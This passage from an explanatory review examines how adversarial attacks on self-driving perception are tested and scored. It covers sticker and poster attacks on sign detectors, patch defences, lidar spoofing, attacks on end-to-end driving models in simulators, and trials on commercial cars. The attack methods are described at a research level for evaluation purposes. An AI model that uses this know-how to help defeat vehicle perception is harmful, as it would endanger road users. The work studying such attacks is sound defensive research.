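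### Standard attack suites and leaderboards

In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth uses only its outputs. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models with it and often found robust accuracy over ten percentage points lower than published. *Auto-ART* (2026) calls this the strongest evidence of systematic optimism in the field.

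AutoAttack is the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models. The leaderboard's maintainers argue that adaptive attacks are slow and, by definition, impossible to standardise, so they restrict entry to kinds of model for which a fixed set of attacks usually gives a reasonable estimate. They also accept outside adaptive tests because, according to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, developers may otherwise adapt their defences to AutoAttack. They aim to show the best known robust accuracy for each model, which in practice means the lowest credible figure.

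*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's entries. The 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit, none published after 2024, averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model scored 93.6% and 75.28%. By the identity given earlier, its ASR was about 20%, so AutoAttack fooled it on about one in five of the images it had recognised. Its robust accuracy is a real improvement on the 2018 figure of 47%, which came from an older attack and might be lower under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs, 30 models averaged 46.69% under attack, although the limit was half as large.

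Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 5.9 points lower on them than the best conventional model, which scored 99.5%. Across the 98 entries, the average loss was about 7.6 points compared with conventional models of the same or similar design. This loss matters a great deal for a driving system, because the car encounters ordinary signs all the time and attacked ones rarely, if ever.

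Standard suites haven't settled how to evaluate robustness. *Auto-ART* describes a continuing dispute between researchers who treat adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, as the reference and others who want measures that need less computation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still found tests that used mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computing. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have also lowered the published robustness of diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input before classification.

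### Re-testing defences against patches

Patches need their own tests because a patch covers a small area but can change it completely. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 11 published defences for pedestrian detectors, using 94,000 images produced with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors. Its main measure was average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

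Without a defence, hiding attacks reduced average AP to 30.7. The following table shows four of the defences.

| Defence | Average AP under hiding attacks | Lowest AP recorded |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The top three defences are almost equal on average, but NutNet's worst result is much better than the others'. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. A defence called SAC had an AP of only 4.2 against one type of patch, and 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a wider range of patches. The retraining didn't include that type, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation.

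These figures come from attacks that ignored the defence. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences, especially SAC, but PAD resisted them fairly well. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to a complex model that makes gradients hard to use, and another defence's relative strength to its randomness. Both explanations are reasons for caution, because randomness was one of the sources of false robustness that Athalye and colleagues identified in 2018, and a defence that is hard to attack with gradients may still fail against an attack that doesn't need them.

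Two of the eleven defences were certified. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) explains that one of them, DetectorGuard, guarantees that no patch within the stated threat model can hide the objects it certifies. Zheng and colleagues tested both against one attack using a single patch. On one detector, the certified defences had an AP of about 69, compared with 87 for the uncertified NutNet and PAD. They concluded that the uncertified defences performed better, which is true for that attack. But all these scores are upper limits on performance under attack, and only the certified defences also guarantee a lower limit. A buyer worried about attacks that don't exist yet could reasonably prefer a certified defence despite its lower score, provided real patches stay within the size and number the guarantee assumes.

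### The stop sign and the moving car

In July 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a car's movement would defeat attacks on road signs. They photographed altered stop signs from various distances and angles and found that the network still recognised most of them. They reasoned that an attack might work from a few positions, but the camera in an approaching car records a sign from many.

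Eykholt and colleagues answered this objection for classifiers with their stop-sign study. Their stickers made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label in 100% of photographs taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of frames sampled from a moving car. Li and colleagues list the attack as white-box, so the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. Eykholt and colleagues also answered the objection for detectors, with the December attack described earlier.

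Lu and colleagues correctly reported that the attacks they tried were sensitive to distance, but they wrongly generalised from attacks that weren't designed for a changing view to all attacks on signs. Developers of digital defences had made a similar mistake by generalising from attacks that weren't designed for the defence. Distance does matter, though, and later trials report it.

### Scoring by frame and by distance

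*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to score a physical trial. Researchers decide for each video frame whether the attack succeeded, then calculate the success rate over a distance range or a number of consecutive frames. Some divide the approach to the sign into short ranges and call an attack effective if it has a high success rate in most of them.

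*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested posters that make a detector report a traffic sign where there isn't one, and its results show why the separate ranges are useful. The table gives the share of frames in which each of three detectors reported a false stop sign, on a sunny day with the camera facing the poster directly. Ma and colleagues prepared the attack on YOLO v5, so the other two columns show transfer attacks.

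| Distance | YOLO v5 | YOLO v4 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5–10 m | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 97% | 32% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 81% | 17% | 100% |
| Average of the six ranges | 92% | 64% | 100% |

The average for YOLO v4 gives each distance range equal weight. If a tester pooled all the frames instead, the result would depend on the car's speed. If the car drove at half speed over the last 10 metres, the camera would record twice as many frames per metre there, and the pooled rate would rise from 64% to 73% with no change in the poster or the detector.

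An average over frames also treats hiding and appearing attacks alike. A real sign usually has to stay hidden for most or all of the approach before the car misses it, whereas a false sign may need to appear only briefly. Success in 50% of frames could therefore be harmless for a hiding attack and serious for an appearing one, depending on how the car combines results across frames.

### What a headline rate of 83.3% covers

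Ma and colleagues report an average physical success rate of 83.3%. This is the share of frames in which YOLO v5, the detector they had used to prepare the attack, reported the false sign. The average covers two types of sign, three light levels, several angles and distances up to 30 metres. The camera used the same settings as Baidu Apollo, a widely used driving system.

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
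|---|---|---|
| Sunny (about 18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy (about 7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (about 80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The headline figure of 83.3% is close to the simple average of these six results, so night driving gets a third of the weight and the very successful speed-limit poster gets half. If Ma and colleagues had tested only stop signs, the average would have been about 69%. None of these choices is wrong, but 83.3% doesn't describe any particular road. A city that wants to know about false stop signs at night should use 47.8%.

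The attack transferred unusually well to other detectors. In the sunny, head-on test, it produced a false stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames on six detectors it had not been prepared on. In a separate digital test, Ma and colleagues tried an older attack, SIB, using images supplied by its creators. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was made for, but between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time on seven others. A high white-box success rate is therefore weak evidence of how an attack will perform on models the attacker has never seen, and one attack's poor transfer rate doesn't show that the next attack will also transfer poorly.

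### Reproducing published attacks

Researchers rarely reproduce each other's physical attacks. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce three well-known attacks that hide traffic signs, using the same type of model and the same distances as the original papers.

| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate when reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (the method behind the 2018 stop-sign study) | 63.5% | 60.5% |
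| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Two of the results are very close to the originals, which is good evidence that the original papers didn't just report lucky runs. The third is 24 points higher than the original. None of the three teams had published their code, so Wang and colleagues worked from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They think the differences probably come from the settings used to prepare the attacks and the real-world data used to make the attacks robust, and they say exact replication was impossible.

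The SIB result suggests that a published rate can depend heavily on who carries out the attack. It also illustrates the lower-bound problem, because someone who relied on the original 60.5% would have underestimated what another team could achieve with nominally the same attack. Agreement between research teams is weak evidence about finished products, however, and these attacks mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on production cars.

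### Controls for a physical trial

A physical trial needs controls that separate the effect of the attack from other causes of error. For a hiding attack, the first control is an unaltered sign, filmed by the same camera on the same approach, which provides the benign baseline.

The second control is a harmless patch of the same size in the same place, since any patch covers part of the sign. Suppose a detector misses the unaltered sign in 5% of frames, the sign with a plain patch in 20%, and the sign with the adversarial patch in 60%. Covering part of the sign accounts for 15 points of the increase, and the adversarial pattern accounts for another 40. If the plain patch had also caused misses in 60% of frames, the trial would have shown that the detector often misses partly covered signs. That would still be a safety problem, arguably a worse one, since ordinary dirt or graffiti might cause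 the same failures.

For an appearing attack, the equivalent control is a harmless poster. Ma and colleagues ran a similar control digitally, using images from the same generator but without the step that aims them at the detector. These images caused false stop sign detections in only 0.9% of cases and false speed limit detections in 0.3%, compared with over 80% for the attack in its best form. This is strong evidence that the attack's success didn't come from the general style of the images. They also asked 121 people whether they saw a real stop sign, and about 21% said yes for the attack, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. This check matters because a poster that people also read as a stop sign is closer to a forged sign than to an adversarial attack.

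Testers also need to vary and measure the light, angle and distance. Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux in their trials on sunny afternoons, while Ma and colleagues reported about 18,000 lux for theirs, so "sunny" is too vague a description for anyone trying to repeat the trial.

A tester can't assume that every attack works best in the same light. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches at five light levels and found that hiding attacks became weaker as the light increased. The false stop sign in Ma and colleagues' trial was weakest at night. These results don't conflict, because the attacks and objects were different. But a tester who used only bright light would have underestimated the hiding attacks, and one who tested only in darkness would have underestimated the false stop sign.

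The defences also ranked differently in Zheng and colleagues' physical test. PAD had been among the best on stored images, but several others overtook it with printed patches because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. The test used only 540 frames for 30 types of patch, an average of 18 each, all taken from 3 to 9 metres away. It is evidence that rankings from stored images can change in the physical world, but it is too small to establish a new ranking.

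### How realistic are lidar spoofing tests?

Researchers also test lidar, usually by spoofing, which means aiming a laser at the sensor to add false points to its three-dimensional picture or erase real ones. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier physical studies. None tested speeds above 5 km/h or ranges beyond 15 metres, and five used only stationary targets. None attacked a vehicle controlled by driving software. At 60 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in 0.9 seconds, and Sato and colleagues put its braking distance at 20 metres. If the attacker stands beside the obstacle, a test at 15 metres begins after the car should have started braking.

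Their own trials reached 60 km/h and a range of 110 metres. Attacks that erase objects succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was within its braking distance. These results answer the most obvious objection to the earlier work, although the threat model still assumes a straight, flat road and an attacker who knows the height of the sensor. Many recent lidars also vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats older attacks that rely on predicting it, so a high success rate on an old sensor may not apply to a new one.

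The study also included tests with driving software in control, and the car crashed into a mock parked vehicle. But Sato and colleagues ran the test that erased an object at only 5 km/h, to avoid damaging the site, and only at night, for safety. They therefore tested high speed and the full driving system separately. Together, the tests make a dangerous attack at normal speed plausible, but they do not measure how often it would cause a crash.

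The surroundings can also change the result. Some attacks try to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, which it estimates by matching successive lidar scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports that conventional attacks of this kind often fail in cities and indoors, where the scans have many distinctive features to match. The paper's own attack was much more successful there. A test of the older attacks in an empty car park could therefore overstate their danger. If a city test used only those attacks, it could understate the danger from newer ones.

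According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an erased object leads to a collision only if the vehicle relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors, the attack works almost continuously, and the object is close. A test of the lidar alone can measure how continuously the attack works, but not whether a camera would have detected the object anyway.

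## Closed-loop driving tests

A missed sign matters only if the car then does something wrong, and researchers have to let the system drive to find out. In a closed-loop test, the system's steering and braking change the images it receives next, so it may recover from an error or make it worse. In an open-loop test, the system processes recorded data, and its decisions don't affect the next image. Researchers run most closed-loop attack tests in simulators because real crashes are dangerous and expensive.

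### Three stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs would make a car cross the stop line. They tried three white-box attacks on four detectors: RP2, SIB and FTE, which the 2024 reproduction study also used. Earlier studies of these attacks had measured only the detector's errors.

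The researchers printed full-size signs, stood them at the roadside on sunny days, and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. They divided these distances into nine ranges and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each range, using at least 400 frames every time.

The researchers then put these detection rates into a simulator, where a car drove towards a stop sign. They deleted the car's detections of the sign at random, so that the detection rate at each distance matched the one measured outdoors. The rest of the driving system worked normally, with a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, from varying starting positions.

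The component-level ASR ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%, yet the study reports no stop-line violations under any of these attacks. The table also gives the average miss rate for an unaltered sign, derived from the study's detection rates in the same nine ranges.

| Detector | Attack | ASR | Misses with an unaltered sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | RP2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 points |
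| YOLO v3 | FTE | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 points |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 points |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15.0 points |
| Faster R-CNN | SIB | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 points |

The attack with the highest ASR added the fewest misses. YOLO v2 never detected even an unaltered sign from beyond 20 metres, and all of those misses count as attack successes in the ASR. Much of the apparent gap between 71.2% and zero comes from leaving out the benign baseline, not from the rest of the car.

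The 5.2% for Faster R-CNN is also a special case, because the test may in effect have been a transfer attack. Wang and colleagues used sign images supplied by the attack's creators, but their copy of the detector may have differed from the one the creators had attacked.

### Why the car still stopped

An attack that hides a stop sign has to work at the right distance. A car travelling at speed *v* that can slow down at a rate *a* needs this much room to stop:

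braking distance = *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

A car braking hard, at 6 m/s², needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If it has detected the stop sign by the time it is that far away, it can stop in time, even if it missed the sign earlier. Misses closer to the sign come too late to matter.

The tracker also protects the car from brief errors. It starts to follow an object after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row. In Baidu Apollo's settings, those numbers are four and six. (Some production cars remember a sign for much longer, which affects the trials on commercial vehicles.)

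At 30 mph, the SIB attack on YOLO v3 worked fairly well between 20 and 25 metres, where the detector found the sign in only 38.2% of frames. Between 15 and 20 metres, just before the car had to brake, the detector found it in 90.4%. At 20 frames per second, the car crosses those five metres in about seven frames, so the detector would typically find the sign in six or seven of them, which is enough to maintain an existing track or start a new one.

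RP2 had its main effect even later, in the last metre of the measured approach, where it reduced YOLO v2's detection rate from 100% to 58.2%. Between 5 and 10 metres, it reduced the rate to 90%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

### How much the zeros prove

With no violations in ten runs, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 26%, by the formula given earlier. Five combinations of detector and attack at three speeds would make 150 runs and give a much lower limit, but pooling them would be a mistake because the study counts only conditions in which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. Its more detailed results cover YOLO v2 only at 25 mph, apparently because the car ran the stop line at higher speeds without any attack. This is plausible, since YOLO v2 detected an unaltered sign in under a third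 of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

Deleting detections at random may also have made the sign too easy to track. If a detector misses 9.6% of frames independently, the chance of missing any given six frames is less than one in a million. In real video, misses tend to cluster. In the extreme case, the same 9.6% could mean that the detector misses every frame in that range on about one approach in ten. The measured detection rate would be the same, but the tracker would be much more likely to lose the sign. Clustering could also help the car when an attack causes mostly misses, because a few detections in a row can start a track.

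The result also depended on the car's tracker and braking settings. In another test of FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues tried three tracker settings at two braking strengths. With hard braking, the unmodified attack still caused no violations. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Baidu Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's, another driving system. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance at that speed to about 36 metres, where the attack was much more effective.

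An existing attack that hides pedestrians also did far better than the stop-sign attacks. A T-shirt pattern, placed digitally on pedestrians in real video, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average. With YOLO v5, the collision rate rose from zero at 25 mph to 60% at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues don't report failure rates without an attack for the pedestrian test or the braking test, so some of these failures might have happened anyway. Still, the results are a good reason not to conclude that detector errors rarely lead to driving failures.

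When the researchers designed the stop-sign attacks to account for the whole vehicle, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The original attacks had caused no violations because they were weak, not because the driving system was robust.

### Scoring a model that drives end to end

Several studies from 2026 test end-to-end driving models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands. These models may have no separate detector whose errors a tester could count, so the studies score the driving itself.

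CARLA, a widely used open driving simulator, has a standard scoring system for this. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers before the run ends. The infraction penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a number below 1. The driving score combines the two:

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

The multiplier is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route after hitting two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

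Very different events can get the same score. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that stops halfway without hitting anything. The score also becomes less sensitive as infractions add up. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40 points and the tenth lowers it by 0.4.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used this system to test two models, TransFuser and InterFuser, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. The attacker couldn't query the models or see inside them, and the attacks affected only the camera images. Two of the three attacks imitated physical interference with the camera, one by sound and the other by electromagnetic signals, and the third altered the images digitally. The researchers applied each attack at every time step, every fourth or every eleventh, with 20 steps per second.

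TransFuser scored 100 without an attack and below 100 in 16 of 18 attacked runs. Its two lowest scores were nearly equal but came from very different runs.

| TransFuser under continuous attack | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, as from sound waves | 0.13 | 64.8% | 0.0019 |
| Severe electromagnetic interference | 0.26 | 0.26% | 1.0 |

Under the blur attack, the car drove more than 700 metres, had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. Under the electromagnetic attack, it covered about three metres of the route, drifted out of its lane and got stuck, with no recorded infractions. The driving scores alone would make the two attacks seem about equally dangerous.

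InterFuser's scores can mislead in another way. It scored only 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 in three of its 18 attacked runs. The attacks are unlikely to have improved its driving. Infractions are more informative, since InterFuser committed none in the unattacked run and at least one in 15 of the 18 attacked runs. That comparison is still slightly unfair, because the car usually drove further when attacked and so had more chances to commit an infraction.

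Sahu and colleagues conclude that attacks on as few as two frames per second can destabilise driving. The results give this some support, as TransFuser scored between 21.6 and 60 in all six runs with the sparsest attacks. But the researchers seem to have run each setting only once, on one route, and the simulator is somewhat random. TransFuser scored 100 when a medium-strength electromagnetic attack hit every fourth step, and 21.6 when it hit only every eleventh. The researchers suggest that the timing of the interference matters, but chance explains the difference equally well.

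### A car that freezes and a car that leaves the road

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks on SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, over ten routes in the CARLA simulator. The attacks altered one camera frame in ten by changing the image data directly, so a real attacker would need access to the car's data path. Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route with no collisions.

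| Attack | Route completion | Collisions per route | Off-road rate | Routes on which the car was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| DiffAttack | 5.1% | 0.6 | 18.6% | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 10.6% | 1.4 | 26.1% | 50% |
| AFM | 17.3% | 1.5 | 40.1% | 60% |
| PGD | 23.1% | 2.4 | 16.3% | 70% |
| FGSM | 42.3% | 2.7 | 15.0% | 70% |

"Blocked" means that the car stood still for too long when it should have been moving. NCF is the strongest attack by route completion and FGSM the weakest, but ranking the attacks by collisions reverses the order, partly because a car that soon stops has little chance to hit anything. Dividing collisions by the share of the route completed gives roughly 6.4 collisions per full route for FGSM and 13.2 for PerC-AL, so FGSM had the most collisions in total but the fewest for the distance driven. This rate can't be calculated for NCF because the car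 never set off.

NCF's ASR would be 100% if a tester counted every unfinished route as a successful attack, and 0% if the tester counted only collisions. Both figures would be correct, but they measure different outcomes. A car that doesn't start is of little use to an attacker who wants to injure a passenger, but may be enough for one who wants to block a depot or a junction. The outcomes also call for different remedies. A developer might reduce the harm from leaving the road by making the car stop, but that doesn't help if stopping is the problem.

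Zeng and colleagues describe freezing as a low-severity failure. That's reasonable for a car that stalls at the start of its route, but the NCF runs can't show what would happen if a car stopped suddenly on a fast road with traffic behind it. They emphasise off-road driving, where their own attack, AFM, has the highest rate. FGSM and PGD caused more collisions, but changed the images much more visibly. With only ten routes, the difference between 60% and 70% blocked is one route.

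The study also shows that an open-loop test can be a poor predictor of closed-loop results. On recorded daytime images, NCF had the lowest success rate of the six attacks (32%) and PGD the highest (95%). The open-loop criterion counted collisions, road departures and large lane deviations as successes, so it could easily miss an attack that made the car stand still.

### How few events can lie behind a doubling

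In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) tested four planners that choose a path from a fixed set of candidates. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. For each scene, the planner produces a path, and the benchmark simulates a car following it. Other road users don't react to the car, so this tests planned driving but not in a full closed loop.

In one test, researchers with full knowledge of a planner called DiffusionDrive digitally placed a patch on a nearby vehicle in the camera images. On a single driving log, the patch raised the planner's collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, while a patch with a random pattern produced a rate of 25%. Every rate reported for this log is a multiple of one-twelfth, which suggests that the log contained 12 usable scenes. If so, the first patch raised the number of collisions from two to four, and the random patch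 raised it to three.

Two collisions in 12 scenes is compatible with a true collision rate of about 2% to 48%, and four in 12 with a rate of about 10% to 65%. These ranges assume that the scenes are independent, which is probably false for scenes from the same drive. The single log therefore provides almost no evidence that the patch raises the collision rate more than a random pattern does.

The ASR for the same log was 100%, but this figure is even less informative. Bouzidi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the planner's overall score fell at all, and they seem to have applied this to whole logs. With one log, the only possible results are 0% and 100%. The random pattern also had an ASR of 100% against two of the four planners, although it lowered the score of one of those two by only 0.01%.

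Their larger test covered about half of the benchmark's 136 logs and is much better evidence.

| Planner | Collision rate, no patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch | ASR, random patch | ASR, adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 44.8% | 68.7% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55.2% | 61.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 41.8% | 52.2% |

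DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose about tenfold with the adversarial patch and much less with a random patch. Most of this difference between the patches is not visible in the attack success rate (ASR). Random patches "succeeded" on about half the logs, probably by chance, as could happen with the loose criterion in the radio-interference study. GTRS-DP had the second-highest ASR under the adversarial patch but the smallest rise in collisions.

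These collision rates are probably higher than an attacker could achieve on a new road, because the researchers prepared a separate patch for each log and tested it on the same scenes. The four planners also had no final safety check on the chosen path, which a finished vehicle might have. In the CARLA tests, Sahu and colleagues credited InterFuser's safety controller with making it less vulnerable than TransFuser.

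### From simulators and small vehicles to full-size cars

A closed-loop test can combine real and simulated parts. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, for example, the vehicle's actual computer, and sometimes its sensors, respond to a simulated road.

| Type of test | What is real | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The driving software | Real light, cameras, tyres and processing delays |
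| Simulation with outdoor measurements | The driving software and the detector's error rates | How errors cluster in time, and delays |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and the vehicle's computer | Real scenes, and often the camera itself |
| Small vehicle | The camera, computer, motion and surroundings | Road speeds, a car's weight and its full set of sensors |

Hardware matters partly because it affects processing time. In the CARLA tests by Sahu and colleagues, the simulator paused at each step until the driving model produced its output, so the model's delay didn't affect the driving. AFM, the attack by Zeng and colleagues, took about 6.7 seconds to alter one image on a powerful graphics card, and a car at 30 mph travels about 90 metres in that time. The simulated results therefore don't show that an attacker could respond to live images on the road. Preparing the attack in advance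 would avoid the delay, but the closed-loop test didn't measure how well that works.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks on a small robot vehicle, assuming that the attacker had already broken into its software. They ran ten trials of each attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. When they ran PGD on the vehicle's own computer, processing time rose by 3,360%, the frame rate fell by 68.5%, and the steering deviated by 0.42 on the study's scale.

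That deviation could have come from the altered images, the overloaded computer or both. In another test, attacks that only delayed or dropped frames reduced the frame rate by about 75% but changed the steering by less than 0.1. This suggests that the altered images caused most of the deviation, although an overloaded computer may not behave exactly like one that receives too few frames.

Nguyen and colleagues also projected false lane lines onto the track, which required no access to the software. The false lines made the steering deviate by 0.27 and had little effect on processing. The test used a real projector, camera and moving vehicle, so it avoids many doubts about simulated images. But it measured steering, not crashes, and the vehicle relied on a single camera.

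The small vehicles moved at 1 to 2 metres per second, about walking pace. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 33 centimetres from 2 metres per second, but needs about 15 metres from 30 mph. An error that lasts half a second may be easy to correct at walking pace but impossible at road speed. Tests on small vehicles can show that an attack still works through a real camera and affects real steering, but the failure rate they measure is not an estimate of the rate for a full-size car.

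Little evidence links any of these tests to full-size cars, and none of the five studies repeated its attacks on one. Sato and colleagues came closer in their lidar trials, which put driving software in control of a real vehicle, but they tested object erasure this way only at 5 km/h. Wang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which results from their simulator correlated highly with physical tests of the same set-up, but they acknowledge that the effect of their own attacks on real driving systems remains unclear.

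A high correlation between simulated and road results supports using a simulator to compare attacks or settings, but it doesn't mean the failure rates are equal. If three attacks succeeded 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in simulation and 1%, 2% and 3% of the time on the road, the correlation would be perfect, but every simulated rate would be ten times too high. To check the rates, testers would have to run the same attacks on the same driving system in simulation and on the road, with enough runs to count the failures in each.

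## Trials on commercial vehicles

Outsiders can't inspect the sign-recognition software in a production car, so to test a published attack on it, they have to print the altered sign and drive past. Wang and colleagues did this with four cars. Their study, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, also reproduced three sign-hiding attacks on research models. Most of the attacks failed on the cars, but two defeated one car's stop-sign recognition every time.

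### Thirty combinations on four cars

The researchers used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE because these were the only hiding attacks whose creators had shown physical transfer to models other than those used to prepare the attacks. They prepared each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign. One car recognised both kinds of sign, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed limit signs. This gave five recognition functions with six altered signs each, or 30 combinations.

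The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, in daylight on the roof of a parking structure. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign correctly on its screen. Because the signs were temporary, no map could have included them, so map data can't explain why so many attacks failed.

Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 never succeeded, for an overall ASR of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6% for transfer attacks on research models. Success was mostly measured per video frame in those papers but per whole approach to a sign in the car trials, so some of the gap would exist even if the cars used the research models.

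The low average suggests that these attacks are a limited threat to cars in general, but the vulnerable car's stop-sign function failed in all six runs with two of the altered signs. Wang and colleagues conclude that some commercial systems are much more vulnerable to transfer attacks than research models are. They suggest that the vulnerable car's manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or used an older model, but they couldn't inspect the system to check. To keep the cars anonymous, they listed five models without saying which four they had tested, so owners can't tell whether their car is affected.

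A failure to display a sign is also less serious than a failure to stop. If a car only shows the sign to the driver, an attentive driver can still see the real one. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, said in a statement about the study that attacks on sign recognition can lead to ignored road commands, unintended emergency braking and speeding, but the trials didn't measure any of those outcomes.

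### What three runs can establish

If a combination fails in all three independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. Any one of the 28 failed combinations could therefore work fairly often, though it is very unlikely that many do. Likewise, three successes in three runs give a 95% lower limit of about 37%.

The interval for the overall rate depends on what counts as one trial.

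| Unit | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run past a sign | 6 of 90 | about 2.5% to 14% |
| One combination of car, sign and attack | 2 of 30 | about 1% to 22% |
| One recognition function, attacked in six ways | 1 of 5 | about 0.5% to 72% |

Runs are a poor unit to count because all three runs of every combination had the same result. Combinations are better, but they aren't fully independent, because both successes came from the same function of the same car. The last row is the relevant one for an attacker who can try all six altered signs on a chosen car. One of the five functions failed against at least one sign, but five functions are too few to estimate that share precisely.

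Wang and colleagues defend using only three runs by arguing that identical results need no further statistical test, and that each approach already gives the car many chances to detect the sign. The first argument is wrong, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The second has some merit, but those chances all involve the same print in the same light. Their practical argument is stronger. Three runs past 14 signs, including two unaltered ones, took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed during a much longer session. They also confirmed with the researchers behind two earlier studies that those studies had tried each attack on a commercial car only once. One of the two studies introduced FTE, and FTE's reported success on a commercial car did not carry over to the wider set of cars.

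### Cars with a memory for signs

The success rate may be low partly because many cars store a sign after detecting it. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one or three seconds, then hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Three cars kept the sign in memory in every trial, and the fourth never did. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a lost object for less than three seconds, but these three cars seem to store the sign's type and position until they pass it.

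Storing detected signs makes a hiding attack harder, because the attack has to work throughout the approach. It fails if the car detects the sign once for long enough to store it. Storing signs also makes an appearing attack easier, because one brief false detection can stay on the screen until the car has passed the spot.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a car's approach to a sign, divided into two equal parts. An attack never works in one part and always works in the other, so its average success rate over all frames is 50%. A hiding attack would succeed on 0% of such approaches, because the car detects the sign in the part where the attack fails and remembers it. An appearing attack would succeed on 100% of them, because the car stores the false sign in the part where the attack works.

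A defence against hiding attacks has to work only once during the approach, while a defence against false signs has to work throughout. The trials didn't cover attacks that change one sign into another, and the effect of storing detected signs on these attacks is less clear. The attacker needs to succeed close to the sign if a later detection replaces the stored one, but success far away matters most if the first detection stays.

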